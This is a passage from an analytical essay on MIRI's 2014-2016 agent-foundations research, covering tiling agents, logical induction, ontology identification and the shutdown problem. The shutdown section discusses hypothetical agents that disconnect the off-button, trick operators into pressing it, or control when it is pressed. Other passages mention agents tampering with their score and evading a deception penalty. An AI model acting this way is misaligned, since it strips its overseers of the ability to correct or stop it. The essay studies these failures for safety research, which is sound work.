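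He limited the argument's scope. MIRI focused on AI created as new software, rather than copies of human brains running on computers, and did not distinguish further between types of software. He endorsed research on the other routes and thought it quite plausible that early superintelligent systems would not be "human-designed software". It is unclear whether that phrase covers large neural networks, which are new software but learn things nobody designed.

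Soares first argued that it is dangerous to create a powerful system without understanding why it works. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit had no capacitors, which human designers consider essential. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The experimenters would never have seen this trick if they had tested their designs on a simulated board with only the features they considered relevant. The circuit would also have failed in a room without a computer. Soares concluded that people must test a smarter-than-human search process, but also need to know why it should produce only acceptable solutions.

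This part of the argument applies to trained networks at least as well as to any other kind of AI, since training is also a search whose results can surprise the people who run it. It supports the need to understand AI systems, but not yet the need for a theory of *idealized* agents, because researchers could try to gain that understanding by studying trained networks directly.

### The machine that makes diamonds

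To argue for his kind of theory, and not just for understanding in general, Soares divided open problems in AI into those that people know how to solve in principle but not in practice, and those that they could not solve even by brute force with unlimited computing power. MIRI worked on the second class. He put deep learning in the first, as a powerful way of making practical what people already knew how to do with unlimited computation.

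Computer vision illustrates what he meant by brute force. An indestructible box might display a picture with some questions about it, wait for answers and print a score. A program with enough computing power could answer the questions much as AIXI would, by treating other programs as hypotheses about the box and choosing the answers with the highest expected score. The same method would work for language if the box displayed conversations instead of pictures.

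The box has to be indestructible because the program never examines the contents of its hypotheses and uses each one only to predict the score. If the program could open the box and alter it to always print the highest score, it would probably do that instead of answering the questions.

Soares then proposed a task that has no box. A programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. It does not matter how the machine gets the carbon or what it takes apart on the way, because the example deliberately leaves out the difficulty of human values. The program has to do three things:

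1. Build a model of the world from its observations, with carbon atoms and chemical bonds somewhere in it.
2. Predict how the world would change under each plan it could carry out.
3. Look inside each prediction, measure the diamond, and carry out the plan that leads to the most.

Soares gave no formula, but the notation for AIXI makes the difficulty easy to see. Let $q$ be a program that fits the observations, $\ell(q)$ its length in bits and $a$ a plan. For the box, the brute-force rule is

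$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, s(q,a)$$

where $s(q,a)$ is the score that $q$ predicts under plan $a$. For diamonds the rule would be

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, D(q,a)$$

where $D(q,a)$ is the amount of diamond in the world that $q$ simulates. The function $s$ is easy to compute, because the score is part of what $q$ prints. But nobody knew how to write $D$. A hypothesis may be any program at all, and the only thing it has to print is what the machine's sensors would detect. It need not have any variable for a carbon atom, and the programmer would not know where to find the variable if it did.

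Even if the programmer found the atoms in one model, the machine might later discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and then that quantum mechanics describes these better than its earlier physics did. It would need to keep the same goal as its model of the world changed. People somehow manage this, starting at a middle level with objects such as rocks and adding smaller parts as they learn about them, without ever being certain they have reached the lowest level. Soares wanted an algorithm that could do this but knew of none, even for the Jupiter-sized computer.

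One way around the problem is to have a supervisor press a button whenever the machine seems to be making diamonds. The programmers can single out the button by hand, so the machine only has to maximize presses, which it could do by brute force. Soares objected that a highly intelligent system's good behaviour will not always reduce to maximizing a signal that a much less intelligent supervisor controls.

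The example shows a real gap, because extra computing power can't make a task harder in principle. A programmer can leave it unused, so anyone who cannot write the diamond program for an unlimited computer cannot write it for an ordinary one either. Concluding that the work is "useful for every architecture" also requires assuming that the builders of AGI must write such a program, or at least understand one. Soares and Fallenstein noted in the agenda that nobody can directly program a rule for recognising cats in pictures, though people can build a system that learns to recognise them. They hoped that machines might learn human values in the same way. If training can also give a system a stable aim in the outside world, engineers might get what they want without writing down $D$.

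Soares answered that training needs a score, and in the diamond problem the machine could corrupt any score available. A trained system might also learn to pursue something that only resembles diamond, and its makers would have no formula to check it against. His argument is strongest here, because these difficulties do not depend on the builders' choice of method. It establishes that the problem is general, which is premise 2, but the solution he was looking for, a world-model that programmers can inspect to find the atoms, would be most useful for a machine that has a world-model as a separate part. He admitted that real systems would not cleanly divide modelling, predicting and ranking, and claimed only that a system must do something like all three to steer the future.

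### Shannon, Turing, Church and Kolmogorov

The essay's last argument is historical. Soares conceded that people are bad at predicting technology far in advance, but he thought they had a reasonably good record of developing theoretical foundations decades ahead when they tried hard enough.

Soares's longest example was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. Poe guessed correctly that it was a hoax, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He argued that chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play, using game trees and backtracking. By Soares's count, another forty-six years passed before a practical program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion. Deep Blue relied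 on shortcuts because it could not search the whole tree, but its designers needed the idea of the tree to know what the shortcuts were approximating.

Shannon's 1950 theory remained useful after a change of paradigm. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to judge positions with a neural network but still searched a tree of moves. This is good evidence for the generality claim in one domain. But chess is an unusually easy domain for theory, because its rules are short and complete and winning is easy to define. Electronic computers also already existed when Shannon wrote, so he knew what kind of machine would run the program, which is much more than Soares claimed to know about AGI.

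Alan Turing and Alonzo Church are a better match for someone who does not have the machine yet. They worked out a theory of computation in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and it applies to every such computer built since. No other example in the essay is as independent of hardware. But they were trying to settle whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable, not preparing for the computer industry. Their work shows that theory can turn out to be useful to engineers who build machines later, but not that theorists can tell beforehand which theory will be useful.

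Soares considered probability the closest parallel, because philosophers and mathematicians had argued themselves into paradoxes about chance for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject firm foundations. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but people use the mathematics in AI systems of very different designs. Soares wrote that researchers who knew no probability theory might have got quite far with neural networks, but could not have stated the assumption that training examples are independent draws from the same source, or noticed when a system gives zero probability to something and so can never learn it. This is his most convincing example of theory that applies across designs, but his least convincing example of theory coming before practice, because gamblers, insurers and statisticians had been using probability for centuries when Kolmogorov published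 his axioms in 1933.

In the guest post of March 2015, Soares had used two other comparisons. Butler Lampson studied covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, about two decades before anyone observed them in practice. Theorists were also designing algorithms for quantum computers long before anyone could build a large one. Lampson's work is closer to AI safety than the examples in the essay, since he wanted to stop a program from doing harm, but he could examine the multi-user computers of his day. The quantum theorists lacked the hardware but knew the physical laws that any quantum computer would obey, so they had an exact model of the machine. Soares had no such agreed model of AGI.

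The theory succeeded in all three of these cases. Soares wrote that many people who tried to lay foundations for a new field had succeeded, but he did not say how many had tried, so the cases do not show how often such attempts succeed. In the agenda, which is more balanced on this point, Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that application had often come before theory, and argued that AI safety should not follow that pattern because mistakes could kill people. That is a reason to want theory first, but it does not make the theorists more likely to succeed.

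The essay's examples also had to meet a different standard from MIRI's theory. Theories of chess, computation and probability helped people build machines that worked, and the builders could try again when one failed. MIRI needed a theory that would make a powerful system safe before anyone turned it on. The history makes it plausible that some theory of intelligence would still be useful after a change of paradigm, but it gives little evidence about whether the theory on MIRI's list would be ready in time or whether the builders of AGI would use it.

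### Passages that are not neutral about architecture

Several passages in the same documents favour some architectures over others. According to the original agenda, the most tractable questions come from the challenge of finding an agent architecture "which is alignable in the first place". Here the theory is meant to help choose or invent the machine. Soares and Fallenstein also recommended working on what people must understand to build a minimal reliable AGI. Both remarks fit the design rationale, under which one good machine is enough.

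They also wrote that people might reach superintelligence without the theory, by building systems from "unsatisfactory and poorly understood heuristics", but would probably be unable to align them. In the revision they dropped "unsatisfactory" and wrote that such systems could not easily "then" be aligned, which makes it clearer that they were thinking of repairs to a finished system. The trained neural networks of 2014 worked for reasons their makers did not fully understand. If AGI turned out to be a very large neural network, Soares and Fallenstein would have expected alignment to fail unless somebody first understood how it worked.

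Soares believed that any highly reliable system needs some components built for transparency, and MIRI also gave this as one reason for concentrating on new software rather than copies of brains. If he is right, there is a limit to how much a theory that fits every architecture can help. It might guide the design of a transparent system, but for an opaque one it might only explain why the builders should not trust the system.

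On a more charitable reading, Soares and Fallenstein thought that a poorly understood architecture need not stay that way. Researchers would use theory to work out what a heuristic is supposed to approximate, and a network that seemed opaque in 2014 might become intelligible later. Soares's remark about probability theory and neural networks supports this reading. So does his statement that many researchers were already developing transparency tools and theoretical foundations for neural networks, and were gradually making up for the lack of understanding. But a programmer who writes a heuristic can choose it to fit a theory, whereas the heuristics in a trained network are produced by training, and somebody would have to find them before applying the theory.

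The generality claim and the design rationale thus appear together in MIRI's documents, often within a page of each other. The passages about transparency imply that MIRI's results would be least likely to help a company that trained an opaque network and had no interest in redesigning it. A donor who read the essay could still reasonably have concluded that the results would help whoever built AGI, including such a company.

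### Did MIRI claim that other work would become obsolete?

The obsolescence claim is much harder to find than the generality claim. It is not in either version of the agenda, the web page, the guest post or the essay. If anything, Soares's approving remark about transparency tools suggests he did not hold it. He ranked deep learning's problems as a lower priority for alignment because he thought people already knew how to solve problems of that kind in principle. That reason would apply equally if AGI were certain to be a neural network.

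The agenda comes closest to the obsolescence claim where Soares and Fallenstein doubted that anyone could begin aligning real smarter-than-human systems without designs for them. Their revision limits this doubt to "most of" the work. They were questioning whether the work could start, whereas the obsolescence claim is that work already done stops being useful. But their point serves the same purpose in the argument, because it rules out theory's main competitor. It also assumes that studying the learning systems of 2014 would not teach anyone much about later ones, and they did not defend that assumption in the agenda.

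Soares did defend it when readers discussed the agenda online after its release. He agreed that practical work was necessary and that a prototype of a generally intelligent system would be immensely valuable for thinking about safety. But he didn't think existing systems were close enough to AGI for practical work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later. One reader listed several projects that aimed at general intelligence, including CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog, a project MIRI had backed in 2008. Soares replied that safety research on these architectures would probably not be useful later, for the same reason. He expected AGI to need more than a larger database of common sense, a bigger version of OpenCog's memory or deeper neural networks.

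This is a hedged form of the obsolescence claim, and it dates from the time of the agenda, so it isn't a later excuse for a failed forecast. It is also better evidence of what Soares thought than a fundraising essay would be, because he was replying to individual sceptical readers. MIRI's staff wrote many other posts in these years and may have made the claim elsewhere.

Soares gave a more definite reason than the ignorance in premise 1. He said that the existing candidates left his central questions unanswered and that making them bigger was unlikely to be enough. In terms of the inequality, he assigned a low $p$ to every architecture then available, including deeper neural networks, and assumed that little of the work on any of them would carry over. This made the case for theory stronger than ignorance alone would have, but it also made the case depend on a forecast about neural networks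 that the next few years of deep learning could test.

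## 2013–2016: what the theory assumed about the machine

Another way to test the generality claim is to check what the mathematics assumes. A theorem about agents can help the builders of an AI system only if the system comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Between 2013 and 2016, MIRI's researchers worked on four problems that make a good sample: how an agent can trust its own successor, how to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, how to make an agent that lets people switch it off, and how to find, in a machine's model of the world, the things a goal refers to. A problem can be more general than its best-known solution, so the two need separate tests.

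### The machine Yudkowsky had in mind

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (transcript in MIRI 2013). Yudkowsky said he had "never held out much hope for approaching a random AGI project" decades later with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project need not be MIRI's own, but its members would have to work with safety in mind from the beginning. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with a very different architecture from a system designed for safety.

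These remarks are hard to reconcile with Soares's promise in 2015 of results that would be useful regardless of architecture, unless he meant whichever architecture *careful* builders choose. On that reading, the theory applies equally to the designs available to people who adopt it early, but is of little use to a project that has already built something opaque. Muehlhauser's guess also weakens premise 1, because although he wasn't certain what AGI would look like, he thought one design most likely, and MIRI was deliberately working on something else.

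Yudkowsky accepted that some parts of the machine could be opaque, and said a good design has places where the builders can use any means they like. For example, the source of a proof doesn't matter if another part of the system can check it, provided the source isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its confinement. Amodei asked about a vision module that Google might build from neural networks. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one, as long as it used a well-understood learning algorithm only to estimate facts, not to make policy decisions. He was much more nervous about learned parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the system itself.

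Amodei was not convinced that safety had to be built in at the lowest level of processing. Steinhardt suggested that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Yudkowsky answered that builders might reuse individual pieces of an existing system, but probably couldn't put a Friendly AI architecture on top of the whole system.

He was therefore describing an understood framework with learned parts inside it. Such a design can include neural networks, but it requires a boundary between the parts that estimate facts and the parts that decide what to do. When engineers train a network as a whole, the same weights may do both.

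### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky worried most about the part that rewrites the machine, because an error there can change the purpose of every later version. He and Marcello Herreshoff modelled the problem with "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles. According to the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, participants in MIRI workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 refined the results before the institute released an early draft.

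A parent agent cannot predict everything a smarter successor will do, since otherwise the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein called reasoning under this restriction Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The parent has to approve the successor on general grounds, and the obvious ground is that the successor reasons as the parent does and the parent's reasoning is sound. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from using this argument.

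Let $T$ be a formal system, such as the usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic, and let $G$ be the statement that the agent's goal is achieved. The parent takes an action only if it has a proof in $T$ that the action leads to $G$, and the successor follows the same rule with the same $T$. Let $b$ mean that the successor takes a certain action, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Statements about proofs can be coded as statements about numbers, so $\Box\varphi$ is itself a sentence in the language of $T$.

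1. The parent reads the successor's code and sees that it acts only on proofs. So $T$ proves $b \to \Box(b \to G)$.
2. To approve the successor, the parent needs $T$ to prove $b \to G$ for whatever act the successor may choose.
3. It could get there if $T$ also proved $\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$, which means that if $T$ proves the act leads to the goal, then it does.
4. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$ itself.
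5. Put $b \to G$ in place of $\varphi$. The missing step is available only for acts that $T$ can already prove good without it, so the parent would have to check the acts one by one.

A blanket rule is worse. If $T$ proved $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every sentence $\varphi$, it would prove $\Box(0 = 1) \to 0 = 1$, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove $0 = 1$.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$", so that $T$ proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$. Suppose $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. By the definition of $\psi$, a proof of $\psi$ gives a proof of $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, so $\Box\psi$ and $\Box\Box\psi$ together imply $\Box\varphi$. But $\Box\psi$ implies $\Box\Box\psi$, because $T$ can check its own proofs. So $\Box\psi$ alone implies $\Box\varphi$, and by the supposition it also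 implies $\varphi$. The sentence "$\Box\psi$ implies $\varphi$" is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has proved $\psi$. $T$ can therefore prove $\Box\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. One way is to have each successor use a weaker system than its parent. An agent that uses $T$ plus the assumption that $T$'s theorems are true can approve an agent that uses $T$. That agent can approve only a successor with a still weaker system, so a parent that starts ten levels up allows only ten generations of rewriting.

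A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical summary, proposed that the parent need only establish that the successor will act only on proofs in $T$ that its acts are safe, and that it will pass this restriction on. The reader worried that such agents could never improve their logic. A more serious problem is that the proposal gets no further than the first step of the derivation, because the parent knows that the successor will have proofs but still cannot conclude that its acts will be safe.

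Loosening the rules can make an agent too trusting. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, an August 2014 conference paper by Fallenstein and Soares, describes an example called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to complete a task at some point, and each day it can either do the task or hand over to a successor. It reasons that the successor will act only if the task is sure to get done, so it can safely hand over. Every successor reasons the same way, so the task never gets done. In the paper's model, naive approaches led either to this paradox or to the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

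Critics asked why proofs were needed, since people reason well enough without mathematical logic. One critic cited the Chinese economy as something that keeps improving itself without losing its aim of growth. A defender of the research replied that even a human mind copied into a computer would need formally verified proofs to change itself many times and keep its values. Arithmetic supports this reply. If each of a thousand independent rewrites has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky doubted that testing could establish even a 90% chance of success, because a superintelligence would face different circumstances from those in the tests. These are reasons to want very high confidence, but proof is only one way to get it.

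The derivation requires an explicit goal $G$, a fixed proof system, and a successor whose code the parent can read and reason about. A trained network has none of these in the required form. It does not act only on proofs, so Löb's theorem does not stop it from approving a successor, and a way around the theorem would not make its approval more reliable. An AI system, or a group of people, would still face the question of how to justify trusting a more capable system when they cannot predict what it will do.

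Unlimited computing power turned out to be the least important of the assumptions. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and five colleagues studied a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The players were programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both of them cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for such a proof to exist. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed. He used it to show that the cooperation result holds under realistic limits on computation, but his agents still have to write proofs about each other's code.

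### Logic as a simplification

Yudkowsky answered the complaint about logic in a comment on Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. "MIRI doesn't assume all AIs will be logical," he wrote. He argued that when people are confused about something big, they can list the deep obstacles and assume away all but one, so that they have to face that one directly. MIRI could state the tiling problem precisely, and several people could work on it at once, but MIRI did not know how to solve it, although any AI that reasons about itself ought to find it easy. He said that the work began in first-order logic because this removed other difficulties, and that the researchers knew logic represents real life badly.

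The comment is hard to date. If it is from 2013, it shows how Yudkowsky saw the research while it was going on, but if it is from 2020, it is a recollection. Alexander's blog ran throughout that period, Yudkowsky wrote about the tiling work in the past tense, and a defender of MIRI who later quoted the comment gave no date.

Whatever the date of Yudkowsky's comment, other documents show that his explanation was not an excuse invented after deep learning had succeeded. In August 2014 Fallenstein and Soares already argued that the problems of self-reference were relevant beyond their particular formalism. In the revised agenda, which was in print by 2017, Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would eventually have to reason about their successors with probabilities instead of formal logic, and described logic as a good starting point. A participant in the online discussion of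 *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also defended the work by arguing that crisp difficulties are rare and valuable, while granting that whoever builds AI might solve this one as a side effect.

It mainly states the deconfusion rationale, though his remark about any AI that reasons about itself also implies generality. Assuming away all difficulties but one is normal in science, but the remaining difficulty may be a product of the simplification. This was partly true of the Löbian obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not prove that such agents can trust their successors, but *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

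Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the obstacles carry over straightforwardly into early probabilistic logics, which seems to contradict Armstrong. But the working paper they cited for results in that setting was about procrastination. An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the Löbian obstacle, which comes from requiring proof, and still put a task off forever. The logical model's general lesson was therefore only that self-trust can be too weak or too strong, with the details depending on how the agent reasons.

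Yudkowsky did not expect the detailed mathematics to transfer. In a 2016 passage that Rice and Manheim reprint, he predicted that any technique people could adapt for a safe AI would have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were unsolved. The claim that a simple core will carry over is easier to defend than the claim that the theorems will, but it is also harder to test, because almost any later work on trust between AI systems could count as using that core.

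### Logical induction

A reasoner can know exactly how a machine is built and still not know what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone with the full plans may not know which chute it will be, because working it out takes too long. Similarly, an engineer with a copy of every weight in a neural network may not know what it will do until she runs it. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of every hypothesis.

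In 2013, Hutter and three colleagues defined an attractive set of starting probabilities for unproved mathematical statements, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program could approximate it. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a criterion called logical induction, which does not require perfect probabilities on any particular day.

They treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a price between 0 and 1 every day, and a share in the sentence pays 1 if it is true. A separate program publishes more and more theorems as time goes on. Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and they must do so in an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Let $V_n(w)$ be a trader's net worth on day $n$ if $w$ is the right assignment of truth and falsehood to the sentences, where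 $w$ must be consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if

$$\inf_{n,w} V_n(w) > -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{n,w} V_n(w) = \infty$$

The trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, but its possible gains have no limit. A reasoner satisfies the criterion if no such trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose a sentence and its negation are both priced at 0.6. A trader who sells one share of each takes in 1.20 and must pay out exactly 1.00, a certain gain of 0.20. If the prices stay like this, the trader can repeat the deal every day and its gains grow without limit. A market that satisfies the criterion must eventually correct the mistake.

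Garrabrant and his co-authors derived several results from this one condition. The prices converge to consistent probabilities. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the market comes to price them close to 1, even when their proofs are too long to have appeared yet. If no trader can find a pattern in certain distant digits of pi, the market comes to price the claim that such a digit is a 7 at about 10%. The reasoner also comes to trust its own future beliefs. Given that its price for a claim will later be above 0.9, it should now price the claim at about 0.9 or more. This resembles, in probabilistic form, the self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to an agent that works with proofs.

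They also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one fund, with limits on how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must vary smoothly with the price. With only one sentence to price, the algorithm sets the price to 1 if the fund would buy at every price, since a buyer cannot profit at 1, and to 0 if the fund would sell at every price. Otherwise there is a price in between at which the fund neither buys nor sells.

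Nobody could use this algorithm in practice. It searches for prices by brute force, and even fifty sentences priced to the nearest hundredth have more than $10^{100}$ possible price lists. It also has to simulate the traders and consider all the truth assignments that the published theorems don't rule out. The guarantees apply in the long run and give no useful limit on how long a reasoner may keep making a particular mistake.

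The criterion requires very little of the machine. It doesn't mention goals, and the traders' bets depend only on the prices, not on the code that produces them. Engineers could get a trained network's probabilities for mathematical claims and check whether a simple betting rule makes money from them. But no finite test can show that a reasoner violates the criterion, because a violation requires a trader to make unlimited gains. A network could give absurd prices for a million days and still satisfy the criterion if it behaved well from then on. Logical induction may help people understand what good reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical claims would be, but it does not show whether a particular network reasons well.

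### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to find preferences that lead a utility-maximizing agent to shut down when somebody presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein described it as a toy version of the larger problem of making an agent accept correction.

The natural first attempt uses two scores. The agent gets its normal score if nobody presses the button, and a score for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its normal work is worth 10, and the operators will press the button with a probability of 50% if the agent does nothing about it. The expected scores depend on how much shutting down is worth:

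| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 4 | Shutdown worth 15 | With utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 7 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Disconnects the button | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tricks someone into pressing it | 100% | 4 | 15 | 10 |

If shutdown is worth less than the normal work, at 4, the agent disconnects the button. If shutdown is worth more, at 15, the agent gets someone to press the button. The agent leaves the decision to the operators only if the two values are equal. Designers can't simply set them equal in advance, because the value of the normal work changes with circumstances and with the agent's own actions.

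Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, makes the scores balance automatically. For a given act, let $p$ be the chance of a press, $N$ the expected normal score if nobody presses the button, and $S$ the expected shutdown score if somebody does. The agent receives an extra $N - S$ after a press. The expected score of the act is then

$$(1-p)\,N + p\,\big[S + (N - S)\big] = N$$

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the chance of a button press, so the agent gains nothing by changing that chance alone. In the example, the correction is $+6$ when shutdown is worth 4 and $-5$ when it is worth 15.

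The weaknesses follow from the same equation. Since $N$ is the score if nobody presses the button, the agent plans as though nobody ever will. It has no reason to keep the button working, or to include one in any new agent it builds. If disconnecting the button saved electricity worth 0.1, doing so would score 10.1, and the agent would do it.

Another weakness is that the agent can gain by controlling *when* the operators press the button. Suppose a project is equally likely to score 10 or 0. If the press is unrelated to the result, $N$ is 5. But if the agent arranges for the operators to press the button exactly when the project scores 0, the project always scores 10 when they don't press it, and $N$ rises to 10. The agent therefore again has a reason to cause a press. Designers could avoid this by basing the correction on what would have happened without the press, but they would need a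 satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals, which was another open problem on MIRI's list.

Soares and Fallenstein considered utility indifference a partial solution, and they thought some simpler ideas would fail. If designers add a penalty for deceiving the operators, the agent has a reason to find behaviour that deceives them without meeting the technical definition of deception. If the designers instead make the agent uncertain about the right values and let it learn them, it still has a reason to stop the designers from changing a faulty learning method.

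Utility indifference requires a utility function that programmers can edit and an agent that maximizes it. The agent must also register the press of the shutdown button as a distinct event. The method involves no proofs, and programmers need to read only the code that holds the utility function and registers the button press. A trained network usually has no explicit utility function, so there is nowhere to add $N - S$. But even without one, any system that steers effectively towards a result may have a reason to avoid being shut off if that would prevent the result.

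Part of the solution reached machine learning quickly. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind asked whether a system that learns from reward would learn to avoid or seek interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method of estimating the long-run value of each act, can eventually ignore the effect of interruptions, because it values an act by the best choices that could follow it rather than the ones the system was forced to make. Another standard method, Sarsa, needed a small change. These results apply to systems without explicit goals of the kind in the table, but they address only the bias that interruptions introduce into learning. They don't cover a system that understands what the button is for and makes plans about it.

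### Ontology identification

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. Soares and Fallenstein stated the problem as two questions: how can anyone find a goal's ontology in a model of the world, and which types of model make this possible? The diamond machine in Soares's 2015 essay illustrates the first question, since its programmers could define diamond but could not find it in the machine's model.

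If the goal already has a definition in an old model, the task is to translate it into a new one. Let $U(s)$ be the value of a state $s$ in the old model, and let $m(s \mid s')$ be the probability that a state $s'$ of the new model corresponds to $s$. The translated goal is

$$U'(s') = \sum_s m(s \mid s')\, U(s)$$

The hard part is choosing $m$. Peter de Blanc explored approaches of this kind on small models in 2011. One reasonable test is whether running the new model for a step and then translating the result gives about the same answer as translating first and then running the old model.

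That test may not single out one translation. For example, an agent might want a randomly drifting particle to be at the left end of a corridor. The agent then replaces its model with one that numbers the positions from one to five. A translation that makes position one the left end fits the particle's movements perfectly, but so does one that makes it the right end. The agent needs other information to know which end it used to care about. Real models have many more details that can break such ties, but they also have many more possible translations.

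MIRI's researchers had a precise question here and some failed or partial answers, but no general theorem comparable to those on logical induction. They had also considered how the problem would arise for a system that learns its goals from examples. If people label parts of the system's world-model as good or bad, the labels may lose their meaning when the model changes. If they label its observations instead, the system must first infer which objects in the world each label refers to.

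Soares and Fallenstein described a training set with many pictures of happy people labeled "good" and suffering people labeled "bad". The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things should look happy, and a system with that rule might fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. They suggested that a learning system should detect what all its examples have in common, such as the fact that every happy thing in them is a living person, and ask its operators about cases that differ. This advice does not depend on logic or on hand-written goals.

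The original problem assumes that the machine has a world-model separate enough to examine, and that its designers can state what they are looking for. The question of which types of model make identification possible also suggests the design rationale, because builders could use the answer to choose a readable model. With a trained network, they would have to work with whatever model training produced. They could still ask whether some pattern of activity in the network represents diamond, and whether it continues to in unfamiliar situations, but MIRI's formal work offered no method for finding that pattern.

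### Ranking the four

The four sets of results depend on the machine's design to different degrees:

| Research | Explicit goal | Proofs | Readable code or internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Yes, as a formal sentence | Yes, for every act | Yes, the successor's code |
| Utility indifference | Yes, as an editable utility function | No | Only the parts for the scores and the button |
| Ontology identification | Yes, though it can be outside the machine | No | Yes, the world-model |
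| Logical induction | No | Yes, from a separate source | No |

Tiling agents depend most on the design, because the main result no longer holds if the agent doesn't act on proofs. Utility indifference comes next, since the technique consists entirely of editing an explicit goal. Ontology identification depends on the design less than it seems to, because making the world-model readable was one of the research's aims, and people can look for a representation of diamond in a network that has no explicit goal. Logical induction depends least on the design, because its criterion concerns only the probabilities a reasoner states.

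The order would be different if these lines of work were ranked by their likely usefulness to someone with a trained network. Logical induction requires the least of the machine, but an engineer could not run the algorithm or tell from any finite test whether the network met the criterion. Ontology identification requires more, but the engineer would face that problem as soon as she wanted to know whether the network was pursuing diamond or only something that looks like it.

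## 2014–2016: objections at the time, and the odds as they stood

Readers began to question whether MIRI's theory would fit real machines almost as soon as MIRI published its agenda in December 2014. They commented mostly online, on the agenda and on the essay of July 2015, and Soares replied to many of the comments himself. Nobody yet knew how AGI would turn out, so the comments show which objections MIRI could have considered while it was choosing its research.

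### Whether theory could come first

*MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the agenda's fifth section, on the reasons for starting early, to non-specialists. One reader of the agenda doubted that an early start was possible, because they thought safety and capability had to develop together. They concluded that MIRI should at least monitor the development of capable systems and perhaps take part in it. Soares replied with his usual example of chess. He argued that writing a chess program is much easier with a computer at hand, but that Shannon's theory was still a great advance on what Poe had known.

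Another reader preferred the example of bridges and aircraft. Engineers knew the basic laws of physics but had to experiment and analyse at the same time, because materials and air flow behaved in ways too complicated to derive from those laws. Soares agreed that practical work was necessary both before and after the theory, but said people should understand the relevant physics before they try to build the Golden Gate Bridge or a 747. Both sides by then accepted that theory and experiment have to inform each other. They disagreed about whether any system of 2014 was enough like AGI for experiments on it to be informative, and Soares thought none was.

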